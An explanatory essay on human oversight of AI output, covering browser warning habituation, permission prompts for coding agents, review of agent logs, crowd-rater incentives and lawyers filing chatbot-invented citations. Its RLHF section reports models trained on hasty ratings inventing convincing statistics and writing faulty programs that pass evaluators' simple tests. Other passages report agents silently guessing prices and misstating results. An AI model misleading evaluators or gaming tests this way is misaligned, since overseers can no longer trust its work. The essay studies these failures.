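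Most of the students thought the College's page was more reliable. Students and historians tended to stay on a website and read it closely, and a professional logo or a respectable-looking web address often misled them. The fact-checkers glanced at a page, left it almost at once, and opened new tabs to find out who was behind it, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. All the fact-checkers recognized the Academy as the more reliable source, and across the tasks they reached better conclusions in much less time than the other two groups. The historians were skilled readers and had been asked to take care, so their mistakes are hard to blame on laziness. They used a method suited to archives, where a reader can't quickly look up a document's author.

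Searching the web does not always improve people's judgment either. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson et al., 2023) reports five experiments in which people judged recent news articles, some of them false. In the first, people encouraged to search online were 19% more likely to rate a false article as true than people who judged it without searching. Searching also increased belief in false articles in the other four experiments.

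The main reason seems to be the search results, since the effect was concentrated among people whose results included low-quality sites. When a false story is new, reliable outlets may not have covered it yet, so most pages that mention it repeat the false claim. Researchers call this gap a data void. People who searched for the article's own headline were especially likely to find these pages, because sites that repeat a false story tend to use the same words. A reader who finds the same claim on three sites may take them for three independent confirmations.

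Lateral reading also relies on web searches, but the fact-checkers began by asking who had published a page. The searchers in the experiments were more likely to find out whether anyone else had published the same claim, which is weak evidence when websites copy each other. If someone had persuaded them to search more often without changing what they searched for, they would probably have believed more false stories.

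Someone who checks an AI's answer has to establish whether the source is reliable and whether it supports what the AI wrote. Lateral reading helps only with reliability. In the town council's report on a second clinic, the growth rate came from a different town with the same name. A councillor who looked up the figure's publisher might find a respected statistics office and stop there. To catch the error, she would have to open the table and see which town it describes.

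## What happens when people must approve each step?

Few people check an output unprompted, so many designers make the check compulsory. The program stops until the user approves the next step. Web browsers worked this way long before AI agents did, and researchers have spent about twenty years studying how browser users respond.

### Browser warnings

A browser warns its user when a website is on a list of sites known to spread harmful software or steal passwords. It also warns her when it can't confirm a site's identity from the site's digital certificate. The list is almost always right, but many certificate warnings are false alarms, because a website owner who forgets to renew a certificate triggers much the same message as a criminal who intercepts the connection.

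Early laboratory studies suggested that most people ignored these warnings. *Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009) tested certificate warnings on 100 people who were looking up information online. On a bank's website, 90% clicked through the warning in Firefox 2 and in Internet Explorer 7, but only 55% did so in Firefox 3, where getting past it took several clicks. The stakes mattered much less than the warning's design, since the rates were only 5 to 10 points higher on a library's website, where people had less to lose.

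People were more careful on their own computers. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how Firefox and Chrome users responded to more than 25 million warnings. The table shows the share that users clicked through.

| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful software | 7% | 23% |
| Password theft | 9% | 18% |
| Certificate problem | 33% | 70% |

In both browsers, users ignored certificate warnings most often, which makes sense because these are the least reliable. Lack of skill is a poor explanation for why users ignored warnings. Users of Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through 35% of Firefox's warnings about password theft, compared with 9% for Windows users. Linux offers no extra protection against this kind of theft.

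Some of the gap between the browsers' click-through rates arises because Chrome repeated its certificate warning on every visit, while Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site. Someone who turns back from one suspicious site and visits another nine times clicks through 90% of her warnings in Chrome (nine of ten), but only 50% in Firefox (one of two) if it remembers her choice.

Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues showed some Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning to measure the effect of design alone (*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, 2014). The share who clicked through the warning fell from 68% to 56%, and they estimated that design explained between a third and half of the gap between the two browsers' rates. Requiring a second click made almost no difference, since 98% of those who clicked once clicked again. Adding a drawing of a stern policeman didn't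 help either.

Google then redesigned its warning, as Felt, Ainslie and colleagues describe in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015). The new version had a bright blue button for the safe choice and hid the risky one behind a link marked "Advanced". Users heeded 62% of warnings, up from 37%, but in surveys most people still misunderstood the warning. The design led more people to the safer choice without getting them to check anything.

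That was possible because Google knew in advance which choice was safer. The same approach would work badly for an AI agent that asks permission to run commands, because nearly all of its requests are harmless. A design that steered users towards refusal would mostly stop the agent from doing its job.

### Habituation and rare targets

Chrome users clicked through the most common certificate error more often than the others, and faster. They clicked through 82% of these warnings, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. They clicked through 57% of the rarer warnings about expired certificates, about half of them within 2.7 seconds. This looks like habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often they see it. But the errors may also have appeared on different kinds of website, so an experiment gives better evidence.

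For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues had 102 students install and rank three phone apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a screen listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them through the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. A quiz confirmed that the students knew these rules, and they risked losing course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

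At the start, students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same screen refused only 55%. Those who saw a screen whose colours, symbols or animation kept changing still refused 76%. Students also refused more risky apps after a day's break, so rest restored part of their lost attention.

The students knew what to look for throughout, and their incentives stayed the same. Nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a risky app, so students in both groups may have concluded that these apps were harmless, but that doesn't explain the 21-point difference between the groups. Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* found in experiments that people who had grown used to ordinary notifications also paid less attention to security warnings.

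More than a third of the requests in the app experiment were risky. Errors are much rarer in most real checking, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This separate problem is called the low-prevalence effect. In one experiment that simulated airport baggage screening, people missed four times as large a share of the targets when researchers cut the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Professional radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

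Some of this is a sensible response to the odds. Suppose a screener sees a shape that might be a knife. To keep her expected losses as low as possible, she should stop the bag if the shape is more likely to appear in a bag with a knife than in one without by at least a factor of

(share of bags without a knife / share with one) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

If half the bags contain a knife and both mistakes are equally bad, the factor is 1. If only 1% contain a knife and the mistakes are still equally bad, the factor is 99, so the screener should let many doubtful shapes through. But if missing a knife is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the factor returns to 1, and she should be as suspicious as when half the bags contained a knife. The low-prevalence effect is dangerous when people adjust to a target's rarity but give too little weight to the harm of missing it.

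Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people answered "absent" more readily but were no worse at telling targets from other items. The shift was larger when people learned after each item whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there had been nothing to find. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts, so the average is probably too high. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed the misses more to inattention.

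Under either explanation, teaching people what a target looks like would help little. Researchers in one project tried seven other remedies, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that only one, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, helped people find more targets. Those bursts also increased false alarms.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

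A programmer using a coding agent may answer dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, nearly all for harmless commands. Habituation to the prompts and the rarity of dangerous commands should both make her likely to miss one.

Anthropic tested this with the 1,053 paid testers described earlier, whose attention declined. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The command never ran, and the research firm that had recruited the testers recorded whether they approved it.

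The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, which blocked 937, or 89%. The published counts are enough to calculate every figure in the table.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the automated check, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated check alone. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the automated check caught but only 5% of those it missed. The commands it missed were the ones that most needed a second opinion, but they were probably harder to recognize as dangerous.

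Anthropic sells the coding agent and published these results in a post announcing that the automated check would replace most permission prompts by default. It says business customers who have switched to the automated check complete about 25% more code changes, so it had a commercial interest in finding that people handle permission prompts badly.

An older experiment by other researchers makes the result more believable. As Vance and colleagues recount, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues repeatedly showed people the same dialogue box in quick succession, then changed its message. Only 14% immediately noticed the change.

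The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose. In one laboratory study of browser warnings, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the lab or wanted to finish the task. This led Akhawe and Felt to suspect that people are more careless in laboratory studies than in real life. Programmers probably do better when their own files are at risk. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss nearly 60%.

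In typical search experiments, people miss 30% to 40% of rare targets. The testers missed 86%, so rarity alone doesn't explain their poor result. One difference is that people in search experiments know what they are looking for, while nobody had asked the testers to watch for dangerous commands.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall in catches from 17% to 5% is a difference between people who saw it early and people who saw it after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random. If it didn't, the second group may have contained more people who click quickly through everything. The app experiment followed the same students for three weeks and also found a large decline, so differences between the groups probably don't explain the whole fall.

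#### False alarms

The most important missing number is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless commands that a checker blocks. Anthropic doesn't report it for either the testers or the automated check. A catch rate means little without it, because a checker who blocks every command catches all the dangerous ones.

Its usage data allow a rough guess for people. Users of the coding agent reject about 3% of permission prompts, and since nearly all prompts are for harmless commands, they reject roughly 3% of harmless commands. Testers late in a session blocked about 5% of dangerous commands. These are different people in different settings, but if the figures are comparable, a tired user's approval is almost no evidence that a command is safe.

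A small difference in the automated check's false-alarm rate would greatly change the share of its blocks that are mistakes. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 commands are dangerous and the check blocks 89 of those 100. If it also blocks 1% of the harmless commands, that adds 999 false alarms, and 92% of its blocks are mistakes. At a rate of 0.1%, it adds about 100 false alarms, and roughly half of its blocks are mistakes.

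#### What users do with prompts and plans

Anthropic suspects that users approve permission prompts reflexively, because they approve 97% of them but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. The contrast suggests that people read the plans. However, users can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

Users' settings are better evidence that they don't want to answer so many prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Users whose compliance budget has run out can turn off the prompts, so requiring approval for every step may lead them to stop reviewing any steps.

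Data from real work also weakly favour the automated check. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database. The figure was 2.4% with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval because their work was especially risky.

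### Errors in an agent's log

Agents also log their actions, and a user can review the log when the work is finished. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use these logs. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm with some experience of agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, which uses websites on a person's behalf and lists its actions beside screenshots.

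In the first study, participants had the agent work on three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. Ordering a pizza went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, and collecting tuna recipes went wrong in five of ten. The hardest task was calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and the answer was wrong in ten of twelve attempts.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got to the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the basket when there were only two, and the participant believed the log. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

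The logs were long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three kinds of summary. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and the second was a short text in which each claim linked to a screenshot. The third was a checklist of what a correct answer required, with a list of assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. But they spent nearly nine minutes on each task with the checklist, compared with six and a half with the others. The researchers tested each summary on a different set of tasks, so the comparison is rough.

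Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this impression because it shows that the agent visited a sensible website but not that it misread the page.

For the last study, the researchers built an interface that combined the checklist with the full log. Clicking on a requirement brought up the relevant text and screenshot, and a symbol showed whether the requirement was met, contradicted or still unknown. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary log and four with the new interface, spending at most about five minutes on each answer. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

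| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People finished faster with the new interface but didn't catch more errors, and they were surer of the wrong answers they accepted. With so few participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the evidence for the rise in confidence is only slightly stronger. Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the new interface's benefit.

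The checklist itself may explain the extra confidence. The researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's log, so if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a green tick. An automatic version that relied on the same log would repeat the agent's mistakes and make them more convincing.

These participants knew how agents work, had several minutes for each answer and were there to judge whether it was right. They still missed 11 of 24 errors, and laypeople in a hurry would probably miss more.

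### Fewer and better-timed decisions

A user who gives five minutes a day to approvals can spend three seconds on each of 100 prompts or a minute on each of five. Three seconds is too short to work out what an unfamiliar command does. Akhawe and Felt advise designers to limit the number of warnings, and another experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues supports this advice. People who saw a dialogue box more often were a third as likely to notice immediately when its message changed.

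Letting software approve routine commands also makes the remaining prompts more worth reading. In the example of 100,000 commands, suppose the automated check blocks 1% of the harmless ones, and the user sees only the commands it blocks. She gets 1,088 prompts instead of 100,000, and about 8% of them are dangerous instead of 0.1%. However, 11 dangerous commands run without her seeing them. She would probably have caught few of those anyway, about one in twenty if she did as well as the testers did on commands that the automated check had missed.

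It also helps to ask the user to approve a plan rather than a single command. She can judge from a plan whether the agent has understood what she wants, even if she doesn't know what each command does. But she can't use it to catch problems that arise later. The aquarium plan would have looked fine, because the agent guessed the child's price only after it had failed to find the real one.

The agent could have stopped at that point and asked. Participants in the first log study liked such questions and wanted more, though two preferred to get them all at once. Asking about every small assumption would bring back the original problem, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues leave open how an agent should decide which assumptions justify an interruption. The decision is easier for steps that can't be undone, because the user's last chance to object is just before them. Anthropic still recommends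 that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Removing prompts has drawbacks that a count of dangerous commands does not measure. A prompt lets the user redirect an agent that is doing something safe but unhelpful, and it keeps her roughly informed about the work. Without prompts, a user who comes back an hour later has to reconstruct what happened from the log, which several participants found tedious.

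She may also know things no automated check can detect. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed the family lived outside Washington state, although residents pay a different price. Only two of the twelve participants noticed. A check for dangerous commands would have missed the assumption because it wasn't dangerous, and only the family could have said it was wrong.

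## Can pay, training and test questions make lay checkers careful?

Nobody pays users to read permission prompts, and a company can't easily tell whether they read them. An employer of paid workers can decide whom to hire, what to reward and how to test the results. Much of the evidence on what works comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for a few cents each.

### Questions that are hard to fake

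In *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008) had workers rate the quality of 14 Wikipedia articles for 5 cents a rating, and compared the ratings with those of Wikipedia's administrators, who are highly experienced editors. Workers also had to suggest an improvement to each article. Nearly half of the suggestions were useless, such as "None" or the same sentence pasted in for every article.

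The researchers then changed the task so that, before rating an article, new workers had to count its references, images and sections and give four to six keywords that summed it up.

| | Original task | With checkable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Useless comments | 48.6% | 2.5% |
| Median time | 1 min 30 s | 4 min 6 s |
| Ratings finished in under a minute | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| Correlation with administrators' ratings | 0.50 | 0.66 |

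Workers could tell from the new questions that someone would look at their answers. The questions also made faking a rating about as much work as giving an honest one, because a worker who has counted the references and chosen keywords has already seen enough of the article to rate it. The evidence that the ratings improved is weaker. With only 14 articles, the rise in correlation could be due to chance, and workers spent some of the extra time counting.

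An employer could apply the same idea to checking an AI's answers by requiring raters to paste in the sentence from the source that supports a claim. Raters would then at least have to open the source.

### Higher pay and bonuses

In an experiment that Mason and Watts published in 2009, people sorted shuffled traffic-camera pictures, taken two seconds apart, into the right order. People who were paid more did more work but were no more accurate, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette. Mason and Watts suggested that better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, and so felt no more motivated than the others.

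Ho, Slivkins and colleagues got a different result in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015). They paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents each to proofread an article with 20 planted spelling mistakes. Some workers could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. They found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus. Paying the extra dollar unconditionally worked equally well but cost $1.50 per worker instead of 97 cents.

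Ho and colleagues explain that an unconditional dollar made people more careful because Mechanical Turk's customers can reject bad work, and the worker then loses her fee and her approval rating falls. A worker who isn't sure how good her work must be will therefore try harder when more money is at stake. When the researchers promised to pay anyone who found at least one mistake, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes.

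The size and terms of a bonus matter too. A 5-cent bonus had little or no effect. A bonus for finding all the mistakes that others had found didn't clearly help either, perhaps because some workers gave up. Workers who had to find 25% of the mistakes that others had found did better than workers who had to find five, although both targets came to five mistakes out of 20. The workers with the 25% target didn't know how many mistakes there were, so they couldn't be sure when they had found enough.

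Bonuses also improved performance when workers had to spot differences between pairs of pictures, but not when they transcribed handwriting or speech with heavy accents. The handwriting was easy, and workers got 95% of it right without a bonus. They got only 75% of the speech right, which left room for improvement, but an extra dollar didn't help people who couldn't make out a word. Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses help only if more effort leads to better work.

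This may explain Mason and Watts's result, since Watts said the pictures were hard to sort when the traffic was slow. Another explanation, from Ho and colleagues, is that Mason and Watts's instructions had already shown workers how good their work needed to be. Other studies that found no benefit had offered a bonus of only 3 cents, or had compared several large bonuses with each other but not with paying no bonus. In one of these, *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, the size of the bonus made no difference by itself, but workers tried harder when it rose from one task to the next and less hard when it fell.

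Ho and colleagues suggest that employers test in advance whether a bonus is likely to help by paying a few workers a flat fee and seeing whether those who take longer do better. In the proofreading task, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found, but time and quality were unrelated in the two transcription tasks. The test is imperfect because people who take longer may also be more able.

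*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of crowd workers who made decisions with an AI's help and found that 41 mentioned a basic payment but no bonus. Some of the overreliance in such studies may come from participants who had no financial reason to be right. But a small bonus might not have changed much. *ChatBench* (2025), a study of people answering test questions with a chatbot, compared pilots with and without a bonus and found that participants tried only slightly harder when offered one.

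### Screening, practice and attention checks

In Kittur and colleagues' original task, eight of the 58 workers produced 73% of the suspicious responses. Excluding a few people can therefore help a lot. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of people who label text with an AI's help, accepted only workers with an approval rating of at least 95% who had attended college. It also used test questions whose answers earlier workers had strongly agreed on.

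An approval rating is only as reliable as the checking behind it, so a careless worker can have a perfect rating if past customers accepted the work without looking at it.

Practice is less promising as a way to make people careful. For *Challenges and strategies for running controlled crowdsourcing experiments*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2020) had 631 workers judge whether documents were relevant to a question. About 38% came back to do more, and they were faster than before but not more accurate. Nothing the researchers tried changed accuracy much, so this may have been a task on which practice can't improve accuracy. Still, raters who speed up with experience haven't necessarily become more accurate.

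The simplest test of effort is an attention check, an item that tells the worker what to answer, such as "Please select the first option." It catches people who read nothing, but it looks different from the real work, so someone can skim for such instructions and ignore everything else.

A golden question has a known answer but looks like any other item. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared golden questions with attention checks on 90 Prolific workers who chose the better of two AI answers. Workers who got every golden question right were more accurate on the remaining items than workers who missed one, and the gap was smaller when workers were sorted by attention checks instead. Golden questions have an advantage here because they also detect lack of skill, whereas a worker can pass an attention check just by paying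 attention. The result shows that golden questions are better at identifying good raters, which is useful for hiring, but it doesn't show that they make anyone try harder.

Employers also need to find golden questions. Liu and colleagues chose the pairs of answers for which a reward model was most confident which one people would prefer. On most of the datasets they examined, the model agreed with people on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most confident about. These questions are likely to be easy, so a rater who skims may pass them and still miss subtle errors. If the reward model scores longer answers higher, a rater may even pass by always choosing the longer one.

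Testing also uses up paid time. Ramírez and colleagues showed workers up to six pages of three documents each. All three documents on the first page were tests, and so was one on each later page, so eight of the 18 documents judged by a worker who finished were tests.

### Planted errors

A known mistake placed among real items can give people a reason to check as well as a test of whether they do. For the travel agent in the earlier example, each check of the AI's visa advice costs 40 cents more than it is worth to her. Her employer could make up this shortfall by planting errors among the AI's answers and paying her for each one she catches. The bonus must be at least

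shortfall per item / (share of items with a planted error × chance of catching it).

If 5% of the answers contain a planted error and she catches half of those errors, she needs $0.40 / (5% × 50%) = $16 for each catch. If 20% contain one, she needs $4. If one in a thousand contains one, the rate in the TrueBit system for checking computations, she needs $800.

In each case the bonuses average 40 cents per answer, or $40 per hundred. But planted errors also take up the checker's time. At three minutes per check, tests take 15 minutes per hundred answers if 5% of the answers are planted errors, and an hour if 20% are. On the other hand, people miss fewer targets when targets are common, and a bonus she earns once in ten answers may keep her attention better than one she earns once in forty.

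The scheme is good value if customers have a lot to lose. At the 5% rate, she checks 95 real answers in every hundred. Each check is worth $10 to the customer, so the 95 checks are worth $950, compared with $40 in bonuses.

She could also collect bonuses without checking by reporting every answer as wrong. At the 5% rate, this would earn her 80 cents per answer for almost no work, twice what she earns in bonuses by checking honestly. Her employer can prevent this by making her state the correct visa rule, or by fining her when she rejects an answer it knows is right.

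Airports use a similar method for baggage screening. Software known as threat image projection occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener then finds out from the machine that it was a test and whether she passed. This makes targets less rare and gives her supervisors a record of how many she catches. But if the same pictures come up repeatedly, she can learn to recognize them without getting better at spotting weapons.

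Workers can learn to recognize golden questions in the same way, and Liu and colleagues warn that a system with too few of them is open to attack. Planted errors in an AI's answers may also differ from real ones, because it is much easier to change a date or a number than to plant an error like the wrong town's growth rate in the council's report. A rater can become good at noticing changed dates and numbers, so her score on planted errors may overstate how many real ones she catches.

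Even with plenty of good test questions, workers can put in just enough effort to pass. Suppose a rater gets a bonus for answering at least 80% of the test questions correctly, and would get 95% if she paid full attention. With ten questions, she might fail through bad luck, so she has reason to be careful. With a hundred, her score is more predictable, so she can relax until her accuracy is only a little above 80%.

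In a mathematical model by Liu and colleagues, the employer's loss from not being able to observe effort shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 reduces the loss by a factor of about 2.4. If workers didn't adjust their effort, the test would become reliable much faster as questions were added. In practice, the employer should raise the pass mark along with the number of questions, and Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred questions.

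### Peer prediction

When nobody knows the right answers, an employer can't write golden questions but can use peer prediction, which pays workers according to how their answers relate to other people's. In the simplest version, two raters judge the same AI answer separately and each earns $1 if they agree.

Suppose two raters each earn a dollar whenever they give an AI's answer the same label. Half of the answers are faulty, and a rater who checks carefully labels 80% of all answers correctly. Two careful raters agree on 80% × 80% + 20% × 20% = 68% of answers. If one of them guesses at random, they agree on only 50%, so checking carefully earns that rater an average of 18 cents more per answer. But if both raters call every answer good, they always agree, and each earns the full dollar without checking anything.

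One remedy is to subtract the rate at which the two raters agree when judging different answers, since that agreement can only be luck. The last row of the table is calculated as if half the answers are long.

| What both raters do | Agreement on the same answer | Agreement on different answers | Pay per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check carefully | 68% | 50% | 18 cents |
| Guess at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
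| Call every answer good | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Call long answers good and short ones bad | 100% | 50% | 50 cents |

Careful checking now pays better than calling everything good, but judging by length pays nearly three times as much as careful checking. Raters don't have to conspire to judge by length, because many people already prefer longer answers. The reward for careful work also nearly disappears when errors are rare. If only 5% of the answers are faulty, two careful raters give the same verdict about 65% of the time even when they are looking at different answers, and each earns about 3 cents per answer.

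A more elaborate version, called the Bayesian truth serum, also asks each worker to predict what the others will answer, and rewards answers that are more common than predicted. Shaw, Horton and Chen tried it on Mechanical Turk along with 13 other ways of motivating workers. According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), workers without any special incentive gave 2.08 correct answers on average. The truth serum and a simple fine for disagreeing with other workers each added almost half a correct answer, while social incentives had no measurable effect. Predicting what others will say may also make people think harder about the question, so the payment rule might not explain all of the truth serum's improvement.

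### Raters who use a chatbot

All these methods assume that answering without doing the work is difficult, or that it is easy to detect. Chatbots have weakened that assumption. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West had Mechanical Turk workers summarize medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model.

A chatbot can follow the instruction in an attention check. It can also count references and suggest keywords in seconds, so Kittur and colleagues' questions no longer make faking as slow as honest work. If two raters paste the same item into the same chatbot, their answers will usually agree, and both will earn the peer-prediction reward. Planted errors work better, but only if the chatbot misses them. If it catches them but misses the AI's real errors, the employer will pay a seemingly diligent rater for answers it could get from the chatbot directly.

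Bonuses for correct answers could give workers another reason to look for help. *ChatBench* raised the concern that a bonus would lead participants to put the questions to Google or ChatGPT, but found no evidence of this in its pilot and kept the bonus.

### What careless ratings do to a model

Careless ratings can also distort the models that companies train on them. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two sets of ratings and found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Some of these raters may have been careless, while others may have had no settled opinion.

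Lack of time is another problem. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) notes that untrained, anonymous users often spend as little as a minute on each rating. The study of science articles suggests that a minute is enough to check one claim.

Wen and colleagues trained small models on reading questions and programming problems, then measured whether people could still spot the models' mistakes. For the reading questions, they used two reward models. One was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models, and the other on people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of question. For the programming problems, they first watched people check programs. These people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

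They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to check the models' work. The readers had three minutes per question and the students ten minutes per program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers.

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
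| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training also raised the evaluators' approval rate across all answers by 6 to 14 percentage points, but it barely improved the models' accuracy. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and wrote faulty programs that passed every test the students thought of.

Lack of effort or incentive doesn't explain why the evaluators did worse. The readers used their full three minutes before and after the model was trained, and they earned twice as much for a correct judgment as for a wrong one. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Most lay raters have less skill and less reason to try, so they would probably do even worse.

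Later work casts doubt on the reading results. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts) reports that the code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models had never seen the stories. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and its training could not reward true arguments over plausible ones.

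Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer model and an instruction to reason step by step. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed at about 50%. They did not repeat the tests on people, but a model has much less need to mislead people if it learns to answer correctly.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say they withheld the stories from one of the reward models on purpose because people in a hurry can't check every answer against a long article. The experiment is therefore a reasonable model of training on ratings from people who never open the source, but a poor guide to training on careful ratings. Ratings from people who don't open the source can reward an answer only for sounding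 right. It is less certain whether training on them makes the model more misleading. When Chandna and colleagues restored the shortened stories but kept the newer model, it learned almost nothing useful, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose.

The programming result has held up better. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect. With only ten students, the rise in their error rate was barely statistically significant. However, the reward in this experiment copied real checkers, who had ten minutes and wrote only two or three simple tests. The model learned to pass such tests without solving the problem.

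## Does holding someone responsible make them check?

Bonuses and test questions need an employer who can run them. A more common remedy is to make one person responsible for the output and punish them if it is wrong. This should work better on lawyers than on laypeople, because lawyers know how to check a citation, have a duty to do so and risk a penalty if they don't. In US federal courts, whoever signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry.

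### Lawyers and invented cases

Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, including names, dates and quotations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited at least six such decisions. When the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists similar cases from around the world. It held 2,334 by late November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

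Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the US entries in October 2026 and found 885 that involved people representing themselves and 587 that involved lawyers. People without a lawyer are lay checkers and seldom have access to a commercial legal database, so lack of skill may explain many of their errors, but it doesn't explain the lawyers' errors well. Entries involving US lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October.

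These counts can't show how often lawyers fail to check. With a few exceptions, the database covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed and filings that lawyers wrote with AI and checked properly. The 587 entries would be about 0.06% of a million AI-assisted filings, but about 3% of 20,000. Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

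In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama describes how five false citations got past several lawyers at one firm. The firm was defending the former head of Alabama's prisons against a prisoner's lawsuit. One of its lawyers drafted two routine motions and sent them to his supervisors. A partner asked ChatGPT for cases to support two points, although he knew the firm restricted its use, and added the five citations without looking them up. The lawyer who had drafted the motions corrected grammar and typos, then signed and filed them. He told the court that he did not normally check citations his supervisors had added. The prisoner's lawyers discovered that the citations were false.

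He acknowledged that his signature made him responsible for the citations, but he probably assumed that the partner had checked them, which is the free riding described earlier.

The judge publicly reprimanded three of the firm's lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the authorities that license them. She considered the modest fines common in other courts too weak. According to the online tracker Legal AI Governance, she reasoned that there would be fewer cases to cite if fines and embarrassment worked. But the number of cases is weak evidence about deterrence, because lawyers' use of AI was also growing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

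### What sanctions have changed

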